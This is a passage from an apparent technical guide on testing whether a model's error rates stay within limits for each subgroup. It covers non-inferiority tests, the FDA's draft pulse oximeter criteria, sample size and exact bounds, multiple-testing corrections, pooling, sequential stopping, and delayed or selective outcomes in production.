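A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the gap between groups is acceptably small, whereas an ordinary difference test looks for evidence that a gap exists. The organisation first sets a margin, which is the largest shortfall it will accept, such as an error rate two percentage points above everyone else's. The model passes only if the upper confidence bound on the gap is below the margin. An equivalence test is stricter because it limits the gap in both directions, so both ends of the confidence interval must lie within the margin.

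Suppose the bank's model flags 2% of 5,000 honest payments by customers under 70 and 3% of honest payments by older customers. The table shows the results for two samples of older customers' payments.

| | 400 payments by older customers | 1,600 payments by older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 12 | 48 |
| Measured gap | 1 point | 1 point |
| 90% confidence interval for the gap | −0.4 to 2.4 points | 0.2 to 1.8 points |
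| Statistically significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Shown to be within two points? | No | Yes |

The upper end of a 90% interval is the same as a one-sided 95% upper bound. The supplier who tested 400 payments could advertise "no significant difference", while the one who tested 1,600 would have to report a significant difference, even though only the larger test gives good evidence that the gap is small enough.

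Both situations occur in research on pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate how much oxygen is in a patient's blood. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* analysed over 10,000 data points from nine studies of one device. It found a statistically significant difference of only 0.28 percentage points between people with dark and light skin at low oxygen levels. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found no good evidence of a skin-tone bias in three devices, but its estimates were too uncertain to exclude a small one. Someone who looked only for statistical significance would worry about the first device and be reassured about the other three.

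Neither kind of test determines what the margin should be. Whoever sets it has to consider, before seeing the data, how much harm a given gap would do. With a margin of ten points, nearly any model could pass. A non-inferiority test is usually enough for an error rate, because nobody objects if the model does better for older customers than the rule requires. An equivalence test suits a measurement that can be wrong in either direction.

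### The criteria for pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters are measuring devices rather than binary classifiers, but they are a useful example because their criteria for subgroups are public and numerical, which is rare.

An oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Skin pigment can affect the reading. If a device reads too high for people with dark skin, a nurse may not notice that a patient is short of oxygen.

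The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these devices before they go on sale. Its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (7 January 2025), gives these criteria in percentage points of saturation.

| Measure | True saturation 70% to 85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error, all participants | Below 3 over the whole range | Below 3 over the whole range |
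| Largest gap in average error between any two of three skin-tone groups | Below 3.5 | Below 1.5 |
| Gap in average error for a 100-point change in measured skin colour | Below 3.5 | Below 1.5 |

To get the overall error, the manufacturer squares the error of every reading, averages the squares and takes the square root. It calculates the two gaps from the plain average error, or bias, in which readings that are too high and too low cancel out.

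As in an equivalence test, the manufacturer has to show that the device meets all the criteria, using 95% confidence intervals or a comparable method. A measured gap of 1.4 points would therefore fail the 1.5-point criterion unless the study was large enough to make the interval extremely narrow.

The skin-tone groups come from the Monk Skin Tone scale, a printed chart of ten colours that an assessor compares with the participant's forehead. The groups are colours 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The other measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which comes from an instrument that records the skin's lightness, *L\**, and how yellow it is, *b\**:

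*ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) ÷ b\*) × 180 ÷ π*

Lighter skin has a higher angle. According to the FDA's figures for the printed chart, colour 5 has an angle of about 50° and colour 8 about −55°, so a 100-point change is roughly the difference between them.

Assessors don't always judge skin colour reliably by eye. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, a different skin-colour scale that relied on the assessor's judgement often classed people as dark-skinned when the ITA did not. A manufacturer could fill its dark-skinned group with such people and never learn how the device works on very dark skin. The FDA therefore recommends that at least half the people in the darkest Monk group have an ITA of −50° or lower.

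The rest of the draft covers most of the nine parts that the bank had to settle. The FDA recommends testing the oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults, at least a quarter of them in each skin-tone group, and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Each pair is an oximeter reading and a laboratory measurement of arterial blood, taken while the participant's oxygen level is lowered under controlled conditions. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers not test the device on the people they used to calibrate it, and not drop participants from the analysis for incomplete data.

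Which error to limit is more debatable. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five devices that the English health service supplied to COVID patients at home. The overall error barely reflected the differences in bias by skin tone, because it depended mainly on the random scatter of the readings. But these small differences led to much higher false negative rates for patients with darker skin, so the devices more often failed to show that these patients were short of oxygen.

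Suppose a device's readings typically differ from the true value by 2.5 points, and a clinic calls in any patient with a reading below 92%. The clinic would miss about 21% of patients whose true saturation is 90%. If the device also reads 1.4 points too high on dark skin, the clinic would miss about 41% of such patients with dark skin. If a quarter of study participants have dark skin, this bias raises the overall error only from 2.5 to 2.6 points. The 1.4-point gap is also within the FDA's margin, although a manufacturer would need a very large study to prove that. A cap on missed cases in each skin-tone group would address the harm directly.

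### Testing 34 devices

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 oximeters against current criteria and against expected criteria, which the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had shared when the researchers designed the study. This table shows the results for groups of 24 participants.

| Criteria | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
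|---|---|
| 2017 ISO standard: overall error at most 4 points | 28 |
| 2013 FDA guidance: overall error at most 3 points | 22 |
| Expected ISO criteria: overall error and skin-tone gap | 21 |
| Expected FDA criteria: overall error and skin-tone gap | 1 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin over the whole range, so it would be wrong to conclude that 33 are biased against people with dark skin. The size of the test explains much of the result for the others. The draft ISO standard specifies at least 24 people, including six from the three darkest Monk colours, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The FDA's draft specifies 150.

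Suppose a device's average error typically varies by 1.5 points from one person to the next. With six people in each of two skin-tone groups, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 1.7 points either way, so the device would fail the 1.5-point criterion even if the measured gap were zero. With 38 people in each group, the interval would extend about 0.7 points either way, and a device with a small gap could pass. Hughes and colleagues found that more devices passed with larger groups.

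They also simulated different choices of participants and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the analysis. A manufacturer who tested 40 people and then chose the best 24 could get many of these devices through. The requirement therefore has to fix who will be in the analysis before anyone sees the readings, and call for enough people that a few of them can't change the result.

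Manufacturers object to the FDA's numbers. RAPS reports that the trade group MDMA complained that many of the recommendations lack a "scientific or statistical rationale", and asked the FDA to withdraw the draft and work with the ISO process instead. Some researchers who want better devices also have doubts. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by researchers including Michael Lipnick, who also worked on the 34-device study. They welcome the draft as a great step forward but warn that it could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refines it.

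The FDA has not made finishing the guidance a high priority. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on a list of documents "under construction", below both lists of priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved it up to the second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency publishes documents in that tier if it has the resources. The 2013 guidance remains in place until the FDA finishes the new one.

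Even the final version will only be a recommendation, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its device is safe. The 2013 guidance already recommended testing on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a team led from Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices and found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have tested on a range of skin tones without mentioning it, but a buyer can't tell from the summary.

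## Testing a model against its limits before release

The bank's requirement already includes the evidence rule, so the main remaining step in the acceptance test is to calculate how many cases each group needs. The calculation is valid only if the developers didn't use the test cases to train or tune the model.

### How many cases a group needs

The smallest test a model can pass is one in which it makes no errors. If its true error rate equals the limit *L*, it gets one case right with probability 1 − *L*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *L*)^*n*. The tester wants that probability to be at most 5%, so that a model at or over the limit rarely gets through by luck. Solving for *n* gives

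*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − L)*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Limit | Cases needed if the model makes no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of cases needed for a test that allows no errors. With a 1% limit, the exact number is 299, rising to 473 if the test allows one error and 628 if it allows two. The team has to choose the size in advance. If it starts with 299 cases, finds an error and extends the test to 473, a model that exceeds the limit gets a second chance to pass.

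The 299 cases must all come from the group. New accounts make up 2% of the bank's payments, so it takes about 15,000 random payments to get 299 from new accounts. Only a tenth of the payments from new accounts are fraudulent, so testing a 1% limit on missed frauds, which requires 299 fraudulent payments, would take nearly 150,000 random payments. Nobody will collect that many if someone has to check each one by hand.

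Sampling each group separately takes much less work. The bank can list all payments from new accounts, draw 299 at random, and do the same for the next group. However, it can no longer calculate the overall error rate by adding up the results. Suppose it tests 1,000 payments from new accounts and 1,000 from other accounts, and the error rates are 20% and 1.6%, as in the first section. The error rate is 10.8% in the test set but 1.97% in real traffic.

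When a test includes a different share of a group than real traffic does, the tester can estimate the overall error rate in real traffic by multiplying each error by the group's share of traffic divided by its share of the test. If new accounts make up 2% of traffic but 50% of the test, an error on a new account counts as 0.04 of an error (2% ÷ 50%), and an error on any other account counts as 1.96 (98% ÷ 50%). This correction works only if the tester knows both shares. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction when testers deliberately run more of some tasks than users would.

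### The exact bound and the chance that a good model fails

Once the model makes some errors, the tester needs an upper confidence bound. The bank's requirement specifies the "exact binomial" method, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *k* errors in *n* cases, it is the error rate *p* at which a model would have exactly a 5% chance of making *k* errors or fewer:

*C(n, 0) × (1 − p)^n + C(n, 1) × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) + … + C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05*

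Excel can solve this with the formula BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). For 12 errors in 400 cases, BETA.INV(0.95, 13, 388) gives the 4.8% in the previous section.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, but it is unreliable when errors are rare. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, however few cases were tested. The exact bound is conservative because errors come in whole numbers. A model whose true error rate equals the limit usually has less than a 5% chance of passing. In the bank's test of 400 payments with a 4% limit, the chance is 4.0%.

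The upper-bound rule also fails many good models, as the previous section showed. This table gives the chance of passing for three models with error rates well below a 1% limit.

| Cases tested | Errors allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.25% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 87% | 46% |
| 1,568 | 9 | Over 99% | 99% | 74% |
| 2,550 | 17 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% |

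With the minimum of 299 cases, even a model whose error rate is a tenth of the limit fails the test about a quarter of the time. The minimum sample size makes a pass possible, but it is a poor choice for most tests because good models will often fail.

To plan a better test, the team needs a rough estimate of the model's true error rate, which it can get from development data. If the true rate is about half the limit, then for a 90% chance of passing, the test needs enough cases that a model at the limit would make about 25 errors. For the bank's 4% limit, that is about 640 honest payments. If the true rate is three-quarters of the limit, the test needs roughly five times as many cases, and improving the model may be cheaper than collecting them.

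### Repeated cases from the same person

The exact bound assumes the cases are independent, meaning an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely. Several cases from the same person usually break this assumption. If the model flags a customer's weekly payment to a relative abroad, it will probably flag the next one too, so the second payment adds little information.

The UK's face-search test shows how much this can matter. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, using photos of 401 volunteers. It reported a false positive rate of 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. (The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to another.)

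Those published figures imply that if the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been √(0.027 × 0.973 ÷ 3,914), or about 0.26 points, instead of the reported 0.5. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the searches gave as much precision as about 1,050 independent ones, which is (0.26 ÷ 0.5)², or about 27%, of their actual number. Because the laboratory rounded its standard error, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 33%. The likely reason for the lost precision is that each volunteer supplied about ten photos, and someone who looks like a person in the database tends to cause false matches repeatedly.

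A tester can estimate the loss in advance. If each person supplies *m* cases, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same person, then

*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

The correlation is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person's results are always the same. In the face-search test it is about 0.3. If the bank took ten payments from each of 40 customers and the correlation was also 0.3, its 400 payments would give as much information as about 108 independent ones. Twelve errors would then give an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 7% instead of 4.8%.

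The easiest remedy is to draw payments at random from a log with so many customers that few appear twice. Taking one payment per customer also works, but it gives someone with two payments a year as much weight as someone with 500, which changes what the test measures. If repeated cases are unavoidable, the tester can calculate the uncertainty with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples people instead of cases. With 401 volunteers, the tester draws 401 times at random from the group, allowing repeats, and keeps all the photos of each person drawn. The tester then recalculates the error rate, and repeats the process a few thousand times to see how much the rate varies. If the test found no errors, this method can't measure the uncertainty because every repetition gives zero, but the tester can count people instead of cases.

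Cases can also be related when they come from the same shop, camera or fraud gang. Testing a model on thousands of images from two cameras gives little evidence of how well it will do on images from a third.

### When every group must pass

If the bank releases a model only when it passes the test for every group, it can run each test at the ordinary 5% level without correcting for the number of groups, whether there are three or 30. A model that is over the limit for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only make a mistaken release less likely.

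Requiring a model to pass a test for every group can reject models that meet all their limits. If a model meets all ten of its limits and has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, assuming the tests are independent. When groups overlap, their results tend to be correlated, and the chance is somewhat higher. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten independent tests, the model needs about a 99% chance on each. If its true error rate is half the limit, raising the chance on each test from 90% to 99% takes about 80% more cases per group. For a 1% limit, that means roughly 4,500 cases instead of 2,550.

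Teams that discover this late may be tempted to drop groups or loosen the evidence rule. It is better to do the calculation before the list of groups is final, because each group increases the amount of testing that all the others need.

### Finding out which groups fail

The bank needs to correct for multiple testing when it wants to name the groups that fail. If it tests 20 groups separately and the model is exactly at the limit in each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one test will wrongly show a breach. The bank also needs to correct a list of groups that passed if it publishes the list or releases the model only for those groups, because each entry is then a separate claim.

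Suppose the bank tests a model on 400 honest payments from each of five groups, with an error limit of 4%. For each group, the p-value is the chance that a model with an error rate of exactly 4% would make at least as many errors as the bank observed.

| Group | Errors in 400 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 28 | 0.34% | Breach | Breach | Breach |
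| Older customers | 26 | 1.15% | – | Breach | Breach |
| Phone payments | 25 | 2.0% | – | – | Breach |
| Instant transfers | 24 | 3.4% | – | – | Breach |
| Business accounts | 15 | 64% | – | – | – |

Without correction, the bank would report four breaches, because four p-values are below 5%. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% by the number of groups, so a p-value must be at most 1% for the bank to report a breach, and only the one for new accounts is. The chance of any false report is then at most 5%.

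Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never reports fewer breaches. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 5% ÷ 5, or 1%, the next at most 5% ÷ 4, or 1.25%, and the next at most 5% ÷ 3, or 1.67%. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which here is the one for phone payments. The only good reasons to prefer Bonferroni for a list of breaches are that it is easier to explain and converts directly into confidence bounds.

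The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of the reported breaches will be false. The tester sorts the p-values, smallest first, compares them in turn with thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and finds the last one that is within its threshold. That group and all those above it in the list count as breaches. This suits a bank that wants a list of problems to investigate and can tolerate one false lead in 20, but not a bank that will penalise a supplier for each entry.

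Correcting for multiple tests also makes it harder to show that a group passes. With 20 groups and the Bonferroni method, each test has to meet a 0.25% significance level instead of 5%. A model that makes no errors in testing then needs 597 cases per group to show that it meets a 1% limit, about twice the 299 needed without correction.

### Cherian and Candès's method

Bonferroni and Holm do not account for how the groups are related. "Women", "women under 25" and "people under 25" share many members, so their measured error rates rise and fall together, and a method that accounts for this can use smaller safety margins. Cherian and Candès developed such a method to certify that error rates are low enough across any number of groups, including overlapping ones.

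1. The auditor measures every group's error rate on *n* cases that the developers held out from training.
2. A program draws *n* cases from these at random, allowing repeats, to imitate the luck of getting a different sample.
3. It recalculates every group's rate and notes how far each fell below the rate in the original data, on a scale that allows for the size of the group. It keeps only the largest fall.
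4. It repeats this several hundred times and finds the value that the largest fall exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
5. That value sets the safety margin for every group's upper bound.

Because the program uses the worst group each time, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of samples. The auditor can choose which groups to look at after seeing the results, as long as those groups are in the collection the program searched.

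Cherian and Candès first tried a simple version of the scale in step 3 and found that its bounds were useless for all but the largest groups. With the scale they recommend, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of the data, so a group with 4% of the cases has a margin five times as wide as the whole dataset's. Below a minimum share that the auditor chooses, such as 1%, halving the group makes the margin four times as wide.

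To flag groups that fail, they calculate a p-value for each group using the same kind of resampling and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Their audit of false positives in COMPAS, described in the first section, allowed up to 10% of its flags to be wrong on average and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, too, the problem was concentrated in the young, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

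They also checked the claim by the company behind COMPAS that a high-risk label is no less reliable for Black defendants. Among 2,525 defendants with that label, they certified with 90% confidence that Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than White ones. But they flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25 when they searched for groups in which the label was at least five points less reliable than average.

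The guarantee for certificates is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, where all the bounds should have held in 90% of trials, they held in 81% of trials with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. With 100 cases, the method also certified only 15% of the groups that qualified, compared with 74% with 1,600. For a short list of small groups, exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction are safer, since they are valid at any sample size.

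The guarantee for flags assumes that the auditor knows the target in advance, and that either the groups don't overlap or each case is simply right or wrong. A fixed cap of 4% on false positives meets these conditions, but a comparison with the average doesn't, because the auditor has to estimate the average from the same data. This may not matter much, since in 1,000 trials on census data the share of false flags stayed well below the guaranteed 10% limit even for comparisons with the average. Both guarantees also need independent cases from the population the model will serve, so ten photos per person would cause the same problem here as with the exact bound.

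### Groups with too few cases

No correction helps a group with hardly any data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

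To remedy this, they estimate each group's error rate partly from data on related groups. A regression model starts with a common rate and adds an effect for each gender, age band and ethnicity, then an adjustment for each combination. It pulls the effects and adjustments towards zero unless the data strongly support them. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data from all women, all Hispanic patients and all patients over 80. In experiments on two datasets, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

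Hierarchical models do something similar. They assume that the groups' true error rates are scattered around a common average, and estimate both the average and the scatter. The estimate for a group with many cases stays close to its measured rate, while the estimate for a group with few cases moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend such models for AI benchmarks, where the models can also show which test questions are hardest.

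Pooling gives better estimates on average, but relying on it to pass a group is risky. Suppose the limit is 4%, and the other groups' error rates are so close to 2% that pooling adds the equivalent of 200 cases with four errors to each group's data. A small group with one error in 30 cases has an upper bound of about 15% on its own data. With pooling, the bound falls to just under 4% and the group passes. But it would also have passed with no cases of its own, because the 200 added cases alone give a bound of about 3.9%.

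If a group with little data passes because of partial pooling, the result depends on the assumption that the group is like the others. Someone probably listed it because they suspected it was different. A pedestrian detector's error rates for men, women and children are a poor guide to its error rate for wheelchair users if its training data included no wheelchairs. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that partial pooling alone doesn't fix a model whose assumptions are wrong or remove the uncertainty about an individual with little data.

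The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of school test results, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a hierarchical model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time on average, even though the model's structure matched the process that generated the data. For very small groups, pooling pulled the estimates towards the common average and away from the true values.

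Regulatory guidance has proposed shrinkage for clinical trials, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which applies it to exploratory checks of whether a treatment works similarly in ten to 30 subgroups. A team testing a model could likewise use pooled estimates to decide which groups look worrying and where to collect more data, but base each group's pass on that group's own cases. If the team allows pooling for a pass, it should also report the result without pooling and show how the pooled result changes if the group is less like the others than the pooling method assumes.

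The right verdict is often "not enough evidence". Even if the model made no mistakes on the six Hispanic women over 80, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be 39%. The team can tell before the test whether a group has too few cases, because the formula at the start of this section gives the minimum number needed to pass. If a group has fewer, the team can collect cases over a longer period, recruit people for the test or ask other organisations for data. A group that needs 299 cases and produces 12 a month will take just over two years, so the team has to decide whether to withhold the model from that group in the meantime.

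### Stopping a test early

Checking whether the model was right is often the most expensive part of a test, so teams want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But each extra look at the results gives a bad model another chance to pass. If a tester looks five times at even intervals, using the ordinary 5% significance level each time, a model whose error rate is at the limit has roughly a 13% chance of passing at one of those looks.

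Designers of clinical trials solved this problem decades ago by planning in advance when to look at the results and requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under Pocock's method, a test with five looks would use a significance level of about 1.7% at each, which brings the total chance of a false pass back to 5%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied the method to results from 206 models that answer questions about images. They stopped testing a model once its score was clearly below 60 points or known to within two points either way. This took 30% of the questions on average, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule, and rejected 86 models early.

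The method assumes independent cases, a fixed number of looks at the data chosen in advance, and enough data for the normal approximation. The benchmark scores were averages over hundreds of questions or more, but a group with a 1% error limit may have only two or three errors at the first look. A tester would then do better to use an exact version of the method or make the first look later.

Other tools stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents one from the UK AI Security Institute that repeats test questions until the interval around the score is as narrow as the user wants. It cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97% in nine trial settings with a target width of five percentage points, and hardly changed the scores. But an interval five points wide is too wide to show whether an error rate is below 1%, so a group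 limit needs a much narrower target.

Pilditch's tool also requires an interval five times as narrow when the measured score is below 1%, so that testers don't miss a dangerous ability that a model shows only occasionally. This safeguard would apply to rare errors if testers scored errors as 1 and correct answers as 0. It wouldn't apply under the reverse scoring, because a model with rare errors would score near 100%.

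A different approach lets the tester check the results after every case and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model's error rate is at or over the limit. Suppose the limit is 4%, and the bank starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 1%. Each correct decision multiplies the stake by 0.99 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.03, and each error multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.04, or 0.25. If the true rate is 4% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore pass the model as soon as the stake reaches 20.

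A model that makes no errors passes after 98 cases, compared with 74 in a test of fixed size. The extra cases are needed because the bank can check the results as they come in. But a model with a true error rate of 1% would pass after about 180 cases on average, while a fixed test that gives the same model a 90% chance of passing needs 227. The bank has to choose its bet before the test starts. It would usually lose this bet on a model with a true rate of 3%, even though that model meets the limit, and the test would go on until the bank ran out of cases.

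Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use such bets to search for failing groups that nobody has named. After each case, the auditor picks the group that looks worst so far and takes the next case from it. The audit can end in a failure, a pass or no conclusion. They tested this method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. With a target of 83%, the auditing program shifted its sampling toward the weak categories, and in their experiments some audits reached a pass or failure after about 20 cases.

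Failing such an audit is much stronger evidence than passing it. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a failing group, because they rarely looked in the right place. Zhou and colleagues count this as a correct result, since the model did pass the audit, but they warn that people may take it as proof that the model has no weak groups. They also prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used up a preset budget of cases. For a bank with a list of named groups, the method can quickly find a reason to reject a model, but the bank still has to test each group in full.

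Li and colleagues propose a rule for when a team can stop looking for new kinds of failure. The team keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next case will fail in a way not seen before, and stops when the bound is low enough. They tested the method on records of AI coding assistants with 538 kinds of failure. To bring the bound below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a correct label. When an imperfect automatic judge did most of the labelling, they needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. That is worthwhile if running the model is cheap and expert time is expensive. However, the bound covers all users together, so testing can stop before it finds a kind of failure that affects only a small group.

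## Finding out in production who is in a group and whether the model was wrong

To calculate a group's error rate, the bank has to know which cases belong to the group and whether the model got each one right. In an acceptance test, both facts are already known. In production, one or both are often missing, possibly more often for some groups than for others.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank usually learns of a missed fraud when the customer complains, which can take weeks. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

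An error rate calculated too early can be badly wrong. In the first section's example, the model caught 124 of 200 frauds on new accounts and missed 76. Staff confirm the caught frauds within days. If customers have reported only 30 of the missed ones after ten days, the false negative rate appears to be 19% (30 ÷ 154), about half its true value of 38%.

Some groups also check their statements less often, so they report missed frauds more slowly. Suppose the model misses 38% of frauds in each of two groups, and that after 60 days one group has reported 95% of its missed frauds and the other 70%. The measured miss rates are then 37% and 30%, so the model seems to work better for the group that reports more slowly.

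The bank should sort payments by the date of payment, not the date of the report, and calculate the rate only when all of them have reached the same age, which its requirement sets at 60 days. It should also check older months occasionally to see how many reports in each group came in after 60 days. A lender can't wait for every loan to end, so it might count a loan as bad once the borrower is 90 days behind. Before relying on that, it should use old loans to check that being 90 days behind predicts default about equally well in each group.

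### Watching for trouble before the outcomes arrive

While it waits, a bank can monitor what it already sees, such as the model's inputs and scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested how much these proxies reveal, using 590,540 online transactions from 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov divided the transactions into six 30-day periods, trained a simple fraud model on the first, and monitored the other five without using the fraud labels. The monitors tracked the model's scores, 52 of its inputs and how uncertain its predictions were. A single score combined these readings with the share of outcomes already known and their age.

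Solozobov then altered the data in three ways and counted a change as detected if the combined score fell clearly below its level in the unaltered data. The table also gives the model's actual F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the data | Detected, out of five periods | Actual F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 | 12 |
| Noise added and some labels flipped | 5 | 4 |
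| Frauds relabelled as honest, inputs unchanged | 0 | 1 |

The monitors can't detect a change in outcomes that doesn't change the inputs, because they have no outcome data. This matters in fraud detection, where criminals try to make their payments look like honest ones. The relabelling imitates this slightly imperfectly, since it made fraud rarer instead of better hidden. If the relabelled frauds were chosen at random, the model would still have caught about the same share of the remaining ones, so its false negative rate would hardly have changed. But the monitors would also have missed a real rise in that rate, as long as the inputs stayed the same.

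They can also raise an alarm when the model is no worse. In the first monitored period, F1 was 18 with or without the added noise, but the combined score fell enough to count as a detection. The noise was strong, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence that they would catch subtler changes.

For group limits, proxies are mainly useful for deciding which groups to review more closely. The bank should run the monitors on each group separately, because a change confined to new accounts would barely move the overall figures. If scores for new accounts shift, it can review more of those payments. A lack of change in the monitors isn't evidence that a limit is met, and Solozobov concludes that organisations still need regular checks against real outcomes.

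### Outcomes that never arrive

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who denies bail and keeps a defendant in jail. Nobody can then observe whether the defendant would have returned to court or committed another crime. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, and the paper cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the problem can make a model look most accurate where accuracy matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

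Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply for a loan. The model predicts that 300 will default, and the lender refuses them. Of the 700 it accepts, 665 repay and 35 default. A false positive here is someone whom the lender refused but who would have repaid. The false positive rate is zero if all 300 would have defaulted, and 31% (300 ÷ 965) if all 300 would have repaid. The false negative rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender accepted, could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. More data on accepted applicants will not narrow these ranges much.

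The most reliable remedy is to accept a few of the refused applicants at random. If the lender accepts 30 of the 300 and 18 of them repay, it can estimate that about 180 of the 300 would have repaid, which gives a false positive rate of 21%. With only 30 cases, this estimate is rough, and its upper confidence bound is about 25%. The lender also has to absorb 12 defaults and may be tempted to limit its losses by picking the safest-looking applicants, which would bias the estimate.

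A court can't release people at random to improve its statistics, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, comparing strict judges with lenient ones gives some of the same information. The bank with the fraud model has an easier option, because it can ask customers whether a refused payment was legitimate.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses how that model's errors distort the measured gap between groups. In the loan example, suppose the second model was trained only on accepted applicants and predicts that 150 of the 300 would have repaid, when the true number is 180. The false positive rate then appears to be 18% instead of 21%. If this happens in only one group, it creates a false gap between the groups or hides a real one.

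*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that selection rates can be calculated without knowing outcomes. They can't replace error rates, though, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

### Choosing cases for people to review

When outcomes are late or missing, the bank can have staff investigate a sample of cases. A purely random sample wastes much of their time, because most payments are honest. The bank can include more of the doubtful cases in the sample, provided it later corrects for having oversampled them.

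Suppose new accounts make 4,000 payments in a month. The model flags 896, of which 248 are fraudulent, and lets the other 3,104 through. Staff check some of those 3,104.

| Payments the model let through | Number | Reviewed | Frauds found | Each reviewed case stands for | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the decision threshold | 304 | 152 | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| Lower score | 2,800 | 100 | 2 | 28 | 56 |
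| **Total** | 3,104 | 252 | 50 | | 152 |

Each reviewed case has a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Staff picked half the payments near the threshold, so each of those counts twice, and one in 28 of the others, so each of those counts 28 times. Adding up the weights of the frauds they found gives an estimate of about 152 missed frauds, for a false negative rate of 152 ÷ (152 + 248), or 38%. Without the weights, someone might apply the 20% fraud rate among reviewed payments to all 3,104 and conclude that the model misses 71% of frauds.

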